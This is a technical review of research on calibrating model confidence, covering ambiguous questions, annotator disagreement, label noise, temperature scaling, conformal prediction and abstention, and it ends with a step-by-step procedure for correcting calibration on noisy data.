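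The results depend on treating Wikipedia frequencies as the truth. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", the reference is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that always says "Elsa" is never wrong, but its error against this reference is about 0.87. A model that gives a probability of 42% to the only right answer to another question has the same error. The tests therefore show that the measures fail to detect a wrong distribution, but not whether they can still detect a wrong answer, which is often the more practical question.

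### Inflated and deflated uncertainty

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests whether uncertainty measures can identify wrong answers, using 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question has a single answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several answers. The third leaves out so much context that no interpretation is clearly more likely than the others, and only a request for clarification counts as correct. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked or rewrote them.

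The study compared 16 uncertainty measures on five models. It scored each measure by how much the remaining answers improved when the most uncertain ones were discarded, from 0 for random discarding to 1 for perfect. The entropy of sampled answers scored 0.59 on single-answer questions, 0.43 on questions with several valid answers, and 0.44 on a mixture of single-answer and underspecified questions. The confidence that models stated in words fell further, from 0.61 on single-answer questions to 0.26 on those with several valid answers and 0.42 on the mixture.

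When a question has several valid answers, uncertainty measures can overstate how uncertain the model is. If N answers are equally good and the model divides its probability evenly among them, each gets 1/N, and a measure based on −log p returns log N. With ten valid answers, a correct response therefore gets the same score as a response with 10% probability on a question with only one valid answer. Measures based on agreement between samples have the same problem, because the samples can differ and all be correct.

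When questions were underspecified, the models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and kept to it, so their samples agreed. Measured uncertainty was lower than for wrong answers to clear questions, even though the missing context made every direct answer unreliable.

These are averages, and for two of the models some measures did slightly better with several valid answers than with one. A smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which reason before answering, showed the same overall decline.

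Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps predict errors. Training separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions improved the same kind of score by more than 0.10 for some measures. But ambiguity is itself hard to detect. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, the usual uncertainty measures separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an ROC-AUC of about 0.54, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for the model's internal activations. They also estimated that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, the standard test for single answers, are ambiguous.

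Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a contrary finding by Yang and colleagues, who created MAQA, that entropy and agreement between samples remain reliable when questions have several answers. The difference may arise because Yang and colleagues asked models to list all the valid answers at once. The complete list is then the only right output, so variation between samples again suggests ignorance.

### Ambiguity outside the model's knowledge

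When asked who voiced Kaa in *The Jungle Book*, a model that has learned only about the 2016 film will answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time. Its answers are consistent because it lacks information about the other versions. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish the answers a question allows from those a particular model can give. On AmbigQA, larger models could give more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

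One method for finding the answers available to a model first asks the model for every plausible answer. For each one, the model writes a clarified question, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film?", and answers it several times. The method keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. It recovered the available answers more accurately than the alternative methods in seven of twelve tests. If the method finds several answers, the model can ask which meaning the user intended, and if it finds none, the model can decline to answer.

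Tang and colleagues cite work by Su and Cardie showing that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked directly, but answer it anyway in ordinary use. Lack of knowledge is therefore not the only reason models fail to flag ambiguity.

### Does reasoning help predict disagreement?

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict how votes would split among annotators detecting hate speech, recognising emotions or judging chatbot answers. They compared models trained on human feedback, with and without step-by-step reasoning, to models trained on *verifiable rewards*, which reinforce answers that can be checked automatically, as in mathematics and programming. They tested 60 set-ups by varying the model size, the prompt and the way of obtaining a distribution.

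On items where at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority, the models trained on verifiable rewards predicted how the annotators split better in only 18% of matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the results were mixed. Step-by-step reasoning helped the models trained on human feedback in 70% of comparisons on the disputed items and 72% on the random ones.

The detailed results make the harm from verifiable rewards look narrower. Ni and colleagues report ten averages for the disputed items, covering five datasets with and without examples in the prompt. The models trained on verifiable rewards did worse than the step-by-step models in all ten, but better than the models that answered directly in five. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, because all but the largest model in the verifiable-reward group learned by imitating the outputs of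 DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with such rewards.

None of the groups predicted the disputed items well. The larger share of votes on these items was never above two thirds, so always predicting an even split would miss by at most 17 percentage points. The groups' average errors were 19 to 29 points. The models had no indication that these items were chosen for disagreement, but their predictions missed most of that disagreement.

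Ni and colleagues read a small sample of the models' reasoning to look for a cause. In 85% of cases, the reasoning of the model trained on verifiable rewards focused on the labelling guidelines and relied on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way. The reasoning of the model trained on human feedback focused more on differences in people's backgrounds.

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result on ChaosNLI, whose sentence pairs have 100 votes each. After seven reasoning models wrote out their reasoning, their answer probabilities were closer to the votes than before in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. This doesn't contradict Ni and colleagues, because comparing the same model before and after it reasons can't show the effect of its training.

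Chen and colleagues also gave each model the reasoning text written by the others. On one part of ChaosNLI, the choice of text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in the distance between the model's probabilities and the human votes. The choice of model explained 83% of the variation in that distance. This suggests that the text determines which answer the model ranks first, while the probabilities of the other answers depend mostly on the model. Reasoning could still have had a large effect on the distance, since texts that all helped equally would explain none of the variation.

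Instruction tuning has a similarly mixed effect. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on predicting how groups of people answer questions from 20 surveys and experiments. Tuning improved predictions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where opinions were divided. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had about 41% less error than a guess that split answers evenly across the options, and extra reasoning didn't improve the results.

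### Uncertainty about emotions

A model could misjudge the exact split of votes and still recognise which items are likely to divide people. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, using 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five annotators had labelled each comment, choosing from 28 categories. The researchers sampled 40 labels per comment from each of four language models without task-specific training, and compared the entropy of these labels with that of the human labels.

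| Model | Rank correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same dataset | 0.47 |

The four language models' uncertainty was only slightly higher where people disagreed more. The rates at which the models chose each label correlated more strongly with human rates for emotions with obvious vocabulary. The correlation was between 0.59 and 0.76 for "gratitude" but at most 0.18 for "realization".

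Each comment has so few votes that the human entropy is noisy. This noise lowers all these correlations, including RoBERTa's, so it can't by itself explain the gap. But RoBERTa was trained on annotations from the same dataset, and its training data may have included some of the test comments. Inoshita and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated samples from one model are not equivalent to the opinions of different people.

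In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that larger models were more confident than smaller ones in labels that no annotator had chosen.

### The curse of ambiguity

A wide distribution may also be harder for a network to learn than a single answer. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) studies this in a simplified model of a network's last layer. Each context, such as "the cat sat on the", has k equally likely next tokens from a vocabulary of d. The network represents the context with h numbers, and a layer of h × d weights converts them into a score for each token.

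All contexts share these weights, so they interfere with one another. Each context changes the scores of its k likely tokens, and with n contexts the interference has a variance of about nk/(hd). The layer works as long as this variance stays small, so the number of contexts it can store is proportional to hd/k. A context with ten likely tokens therefore takes about ten times as much capacity to store as a context with one.

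The training text adds another difficulty, because it shows only one next token at a time. If "mat", "floor" and "couch" are equally likely, an example with "mat" raises the score of "mat" and lowers the other two. In the simplified model, these updates add (k − 1)/k² to the variance of the valid tokens' scores at each step, while the loss removes 2/k of the existing variance. The two balance at a variance of (k − 1)/(2k). The resulting KL divergence is about half the variance:

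error floor = (k − 1)/(4k)

The floor is zero for one valid token, 0.125 for two and 0.225 for ten, and it never exceeds 0.25. With ten valid tokens, a model would typically give a token with a true probability of 10% between about 4% and 16%. The formula assumes training steps of size 1. Smaller steps lower the floor in proportion, so the floor isn't a fixed limit for real models.

The theory predicts that a model's probabilities will be inaccurate, but not that they will always be overconfident. Random variation in the scores makes one valid token seem more likely than the others, so the top-ranked token gets too much probability. Limited capacity and short training can instead leave probability on tokens that should have none, which makes the prediction too spread out.

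In experiments, the excess spread was the larger effect. Zucchet and colleagues trained a small language model on artificial text in which each word depended only on the previous two, so they knew the true probabilities. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the model was less accurate on the more ambiguous ones. It consistently gave some probability to words that could not come next, and its entropy was too high. Using larger internal representations, or training on the full distribution instead of single words, helped mainly with ambiguous contexts.

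They found a similar loss of accuracy in OLMo-2 1B, a pretrained base model, although they had to use the 13-billion-parameter version as a stand-in for the truth. The curse of ambiguity may therefore explain why base models represent wide distributions poorly, but not why instruction-tuned models so often give only one answer. Post-training is the more likely cause of that, because Tomov and colleagues found that entropy collapsed in the instruction-tuned versions of the models they tested.

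## Which corrections work on noisy data?

Most corrections adjust a model's probabilities to fit a set of labels, so they also fit the errors in those labels. Temperature scaling on noisy labels can make a well-calibrated model underconfident. Correcting for the label errors works well if we know how common they are, but is less reliable if we have to estimate their frequency from the noisy data. Some popular training methods don't recover the true class probability even with unlimited data. The safest starting point is a small set of carefully checked labels.

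### Temperature scaling on noisy labels

Penso tested temperature scaling on three medical image datasets. The networks had learned from correct labels, but 20% of the held-out labels for choosing the temperature were wrong. The table shows the ECE against correct test labels:

| Images | Accuracy | No correction | Temperature from correct labels | Temperature from noisy labels | Noise-aware temperature |
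|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 66% | 1.9 points | 1.5 | 11.9 | 1.5 |
| Skin lesions | 88% | 4.4 | 3.1 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Colon tissue | 85% | 13.1 | 2.2 | 11.9 | 2.4 |

The chest X-ray network needed almost no correction. It was right on 66% of the images but would match only about 53% of the noisy labels, so temperature scaling lowered its confidence towards 53%. That should make it about 13 points underconfident, close to the measured error of 12 points. The colon network needed a correction, but correcting it with noisy labels probably turned its overconfidence into underconfidence of about the same size.

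Accuracy doesn't show when temperature scaling has made calibration worse, because temperature scaling never changes a model's answers. Label noise also affects training much less than it affects temperature scaling. When Penso added 10% noise to both the training and held-out labels for skin lesions, accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 90.2%, but temperature scaling then raised the network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.0 to 8.1 points.

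### Allowing for a known noise rate

The noise-aware version in the last column uses the temperature that gives the lowest noise-corrected ECE, the measure described earlier. It did almost as well as temperature scaling on correct labels, but it was given the exact noise rate in this test.

Penso also tried estimating the noise rates during training. On a version of the chest X-rays without the large "no finding" class, with 20% noise, the noise-aware method had an ECE of 6.4 points with the estimated rates and 3.3 with the true rates, compared with 10.5 for ordinary temperature scaling. On the full dataset, where more than 60% of the images show no disease, the estimated rates were unreliable. The noise-aware method did worse than ignoring the noise with 5% noise (12.8 points compared with 5.9), but better with 20% noise (7.3 compared with 12.0).

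Relabelling a sample gives a better estimate of the noise rate, but then it may be simpler to use the new labels directly. Suppose a two-class model is 85% accurate and 20% of the labels are flipped. An estimate of its accuracy from 300 relabelled cases has a standard error of 2.1 points. If we instead use those cases only to estimate the noise rate, then use that rate to correct the accuracy measured on 5,000 noisy labels, the standard error is about 2.9 points. The noise-aware method is therefore most useful when the noise rate is already known, as it can be when an organisation randomises some labels to protect people's privacy.

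### Giving suspicious labels less weight

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LWCAL*, propose a correction for tabular data that doesn't need a noise rate. Their method, LWCal, calculates the model's log loss on each held-out label. It gives less weight to labels with unusually high loss because they contradict the model, down to a tenth of the weight of a label with the median loss. It then fits isotonic calibration to the weighted labels.

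They tested it with random forests on nine small two-class datasets. The training and held-out labels were noisy, but the test labels were correct.

| Wrong labels | ECE without correction | Isotonic calibration | LWCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.8 points | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 19.7 | 15.1 | 7.4 |
| 30% | 21.2 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| 40% | 18.5 | 16.6 | 19.8 |

At 40% noise, LWCal gave worse results than no correction. When errors affected one class more than the other, its ECE was no better than that of ordinary isotonic calibration, and its log loss was worse than with no correction (0.450 compared with 0.428). A second version gradually returns to the original probabilities as the share of labels that contradict the model rises from 29% to 41%. It lowered the log loss under uneven noise to 0.410.

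Like the small-loss filters described earlier, LWCal can mistake hard cases for wrong labels when the classes overlap. If many correctly labelled inputs each have a 70% chance of being class 1, it gives the 0 labels a tenth of the weight of the 1 labels, which raises a calibrated model's confidence from 70% to 96%. The second version lowers this only to 94%, because just 30% of the labels contradict the model. The effect would be smaller on a mixture of easy and hard inputs, but in the same direction. In the experiments, LWCal increased the average ECE on only one dataset, an artificial one with many weak features.

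### Using the examples in a prompt

A language model that classifies text often gets a few labelled examples in its prompt. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) uses these examples to check the model's confidence. At each example, the method records the probabilities that the model gives to the possible labels before it reads the correct one. A small network called CalibFormer then compares these predictions with the correct labels and estimates the chance that the model's label for a new text is right.

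CalibFormer was trained on three language models and ten tasks, then tested on four other models and eight other tasks. With randomly chosen examples, it reduced the average ECE of Gemini-2.5-flash from 12.2 to 4.5 points. Fitting a temperature to the examples in the prompt reduced it to 6.7 at best. CalibFormer also reduced the ECE of Phi-4-mini, a smaller model, from 25.7 to 7.2. It sometimes made the calibration of a well-calibrated model slightly worse. On one task, the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 4.3 to 6.3 points.

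CalibFormer treats the labels in the prompt as correct. Dhar and colleagues found that it performed well with noisy estimates of the model's probabilities, but that doesn't show how well it would work with wrong labels. The Gemini prompts had only five to eight examples, so one wrong label would affect 12% to 20% of the evidence. The wrong label would make a correct prediction look like a mistake and would probably lower the estimated confidence. Calibration rewards for language models also depend on correct labels, because they compare confidence with an answer key.

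### Majority votes or soft labels?

If several people have labelled each item, a developer can train on the majority label or on the full split of votes. Which is better depends on whether people disagree because they were careless or because the item is ambiguous. Suppose five annotators each make a careless mistake on 20% of clear two-class items. The majority label is then wrong on only 6% of the items, while a model trained on the split would learn to give the wrong class a 20% probability. But if an item is ambiguous and 60% of people would choose A, a model trained on the majority label of a large crowd would learn to give A a probability of 100% instead of 60%.

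Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two approaches on ChaosNLI sentence pairs, politeness ratings, and the more ambiguous CIFAR-10H photographs. They trained a small classifier on a pretrained model's fixed features, with ten random seeds for each approach.

Soft labels raised accuracy on ChaosNLI from 52% to 55% and made no clear difference to accuracy on the other two datasets. They also brought the models' probabilities closer to the votes. The paper reports that the KL divergence fell by 32% on average, but the falls in its results are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average 20%.

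Soft labels raised the correlation between the entropy of a model's predictions and the entropy of the votes by an average of 61% in relative terms. Most of this increase comes from ChaosNLI, where the correlation more than doubled, but only from 0.13 to 0.28. It rose from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs, and by 24% on the politeness ratings, which had about seven votes per item. Soft labels therefore help a model predict which items people disagree on, but much of the disagreement remains unpredicted.

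Singh and colleagues argue that the votes are the correct target when people legitimately disagree. That seems right for politeness, where the model should predict people's opinions. It's less convincing for photographs of animals, because a blurred photograph of a cat still has a correct label.

### Training methods with the wrong target

*Label smoothing* lowers the training target for the recorded class from the usual 100%. With two classes and a smoothing of 0.2, the target is 90% for the recorded class and 10% for the other. Training stops pushing the scores apart once confidence reaches 90%, which limits the damage from memorisation. But smoothing lowers the target by the same amount for ambiguous inputs as for clear ones. On the inputs from earlier that are 70% likely to be class 1, a memorising model would be 90% confident but right only 58% of the time.

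Label smoothing has the same effect on the ideal prediction as random label noise. In Olmin and Lindsten's formula, random noise mixes the true class probabilities with a uniform distribution, and label smoothing applies the same mixture to the training labels. With two classes, smoothing of 0.2 has the same effect as randomly flipping 10% of the labels. If the labels already contain random errors, smoothing moves the model's probabilities even further from the true ones.

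*Noise-robust losses* keep the same best solution under certain kinds of label noise. One example is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. If class 1 of two has a 70% chance and the model gives it probability q, the average loss is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which is lowest at q = 100%. Random flips that reduce the 70% to 62% don't change this. The model still picks the more likely class, but gives it a probability of 100% even when the answer is in doubt. Olmin and Lindsten proved that no robust loss is guaranteed to recover the true probabilities, and that the main family of such losses doesn't guarantee calibration either. They also found that models trained with robust losses can still memorise wrong labels.

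The table shows what a model would learn with each method about two kinds of input when 20% of the labels are flipped at random, assuming unlimited data and no memorisation.

| Training method | Input that certainly belongs to class 1 | Input with a 70% chance of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, with early stopping | 80% | 62% |
| Log loss with a smoothing of 0.2 | 74% | 60% |
| Soft labels, if each annotator flips 20% of answers | 80% | 62% |
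| Noise-robust loss, 1 − p | 100% | 100% |
| Forward correction with the exact noise rate | 100% | 70% |

Only forward correction recovers the true probabilities, but Feng and colleagues showed that it can fail when the model memorises its training data. Early stopping prevents memorisation, but the model still predicts the recorded labels, so early stopping works best when combined with a correction for noise. Mixup, ensembles and label smoothing can lower confidence even when it wasn't too high.

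### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers and lets the user choose how often the set should contain the right one. De Melo Costa and colleagues used it on tabular models.

Suppose a doctor wants a set of diagnoses that includes the right one 80% of the time, and has nine held-out scans with known diagnoses. The model gave the right diagnoses probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%. Conformal prediction takes the eighth highest, 30%, as its cutoff and includes every diagnosis with at least that probability. If a new scan gets 50% for pneumonia, 35% for bronchitis and 15% for healthy, the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis. If it gets 90% for pneumonia, the set contains only pneumonia.

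The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If all ten scans come from the same source, the probability the model gives the new scan's right diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. It ranks in the top eight 80% of the time, which puts it at or above the cutoff. In general, with n held-out cases and a target of 1 − α, the cutoff is the probability ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although a poor model will usually need larger sets.

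The 80% is an average over all scans, so the rate can be much lower for some kinds of scan. In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) tested 17 pretrained models. With CLIP features on ImageNet and a target of 90%, the sets contained the right class for 90% of images overall but only 43% of images in the worst class. Part of this gap is probably chance, since the lowest of 1,000 estimates tends to be too low. An adaptive method, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely class downwards, raised the worst class to 56%, but its sets contained 9.5 classes on average, compared with 3.0 for the simple cutoff. Penso cites a proof that no method can guarantee the target for every individual input without further assumptions about the data.

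Better calibration can make prediction sets larger and therefore less useful. When Fillioux and colleagues applied a temperature of 1.1 to a DINOv2 model, its ECE fell from 2.9 to 1.8 points, but its adaptive sets grew from 7.5 to 10.5 classes. Flatter probabilities give more weight to unlikely classes, so the sets include more of them. The coverage guarantee can also fail when the new images differ from the held-out ones.

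### Conformal prediction with wrong labels

If the held-out labels are noisy, the guarantee applies to the recorded label, and the prediction sets can become much larger. Penso replaced 20% of the held-out labels on CIFAR-100 with random ones from all 100 classes. The adaptive sets grew from an average of 6.5 classes to 50.5, and they contained the right class 99.8% of the time, compared with a target of 90%.

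The sets get this large because containing every label that wasn't replaced would cover only 80% of the recorded labels. To reach 90%, they must also contain half of the random labels, which takes about half of all the classes. On ImageNet, the sets grew from 17 to 503 of the 1,000 classes.

A noise-aware version subtracts the share of random labels that a set would contain by chance. On CIFAR-100, it brought the average set size back to 6.4 classes, and the sets contained the right class 89.9% of the time. Adding a safety margin for a formal guarantee raised these figures to 9.0 classes and 93%. Penso also tried the method on real annotators' errors, treating them as random. With adaptive sets, it met the 90% target in three of four tests and reached 88.5% in the other.

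Systematic errors can instead make the sets too small. If labellers record every case of a rare disease as a common one, a set that contains only the common disease will satisfy the guarantee for the recorded label but miss every case of the rare one.

### Declining to answer

A model can also *abstain* when its confidence is too low and pass those cases to a person. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such models with a perfect selector, which accepts all of the model's correct answers and rejects all of its wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time, the perfect selector could answer 60% of the cases without a mistake.

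No real model can do this when the classes overlap. For the two bell curves, we can calculate how accurate the best possible model is when it answers only its most confident cases:

| Distance δ | All cases | Most confident half | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 69% | 79% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 66% | 74% |

At δ = 0.5, the best model still gets about a quarter of its answers wrong after declining 90% of the cases. A perfect selector would keep only cases the model gets right. The gap comes entirely from the overlap between the classes, so neither a larger model nor better calibration can close it. Passing the difficult cases to a doctor who sees only the same measurement won't help either, but a second measurement might.

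Rabanser and Papernot proved that the gap is at most the sum of several errors, including the Bayes error among the answered cases and errors from the model's limits, sampling, changes in the data and ranking the cases in the wrong order. They also found that accuracy after abstention was lower on photographs where annotators disagreed more.

Most recalibration methods do little to improve how a model ranks cases by confidence. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two cases has the higher confidence, so a model that answers only the half of cases it is most confident about will answer the same ones as before. With more classes, it can change the ranking slightly. In image tests, temperature scaling improved expected calibration error (ECE) but hardly changed the gap, while ensembles reduced the gap most.

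Recalibration matters more when the model answers only above a fixed confidence, such as 90%. A temperature fitted to labels with 20% random errors could make the model decline nearly everything. Noisy test labels can also make abstention look useless. If 20% of two-class labels are flipped at random, expected measured accuracy can't exceed 80%, even on cases where the model is always right.

### A procedure for noisy data

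1. Relabel a random sample of held-out cases as carefully as possible. With 300 cases and a model that is 85% accurate, the margin of error is about 4 points, enough to detect a calibration gap of 10 points but not one of 2. Don't relabel only the cases where the model and the label disagree, because that makes the model look more accurate than it is. If careful labellers still disagree with one another, the case is probably ambiguous.

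2. Compare the model with simple baselines on the relabelled cases, using log loss. One baseline should always predict the overall class frequencies, and another could be logistic regression. If the pretrained model is hardly better than the class frequencies, the inputs may contain little information about the class, and a new measurement may help more than any correction. If it has good accuracy but a worse log loss than the class frequencies, it's probably overconfident.

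3. Check the direction of the error. Calculate the signed calibration gap, first for all the relabelled cases and then separately for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. With two classes, also compare the average probability of class 1 with its actual share.

4. Choose the correction that fits the error, and test it on relabelled cases that played no part in fitting it.
   - If the gap is within the margin of error, leave the model alone.
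   - If the model is overconfident or underconfident throughout, fit one temperature to the relabelled cases.
   - If its probabilities are too high or too low for everyone, add a constant to the scores as well.
   - If the noise rate is already known and the errors are roughly random, use the noise-aware temperature on the larger noisy set.
   - If the model has memorised wrong labels, retrain it with early stopping before correcting its confidence.
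   - If people genuinely disagree and the aim is to predict their answers, collect several votes per item and train on soft labels.
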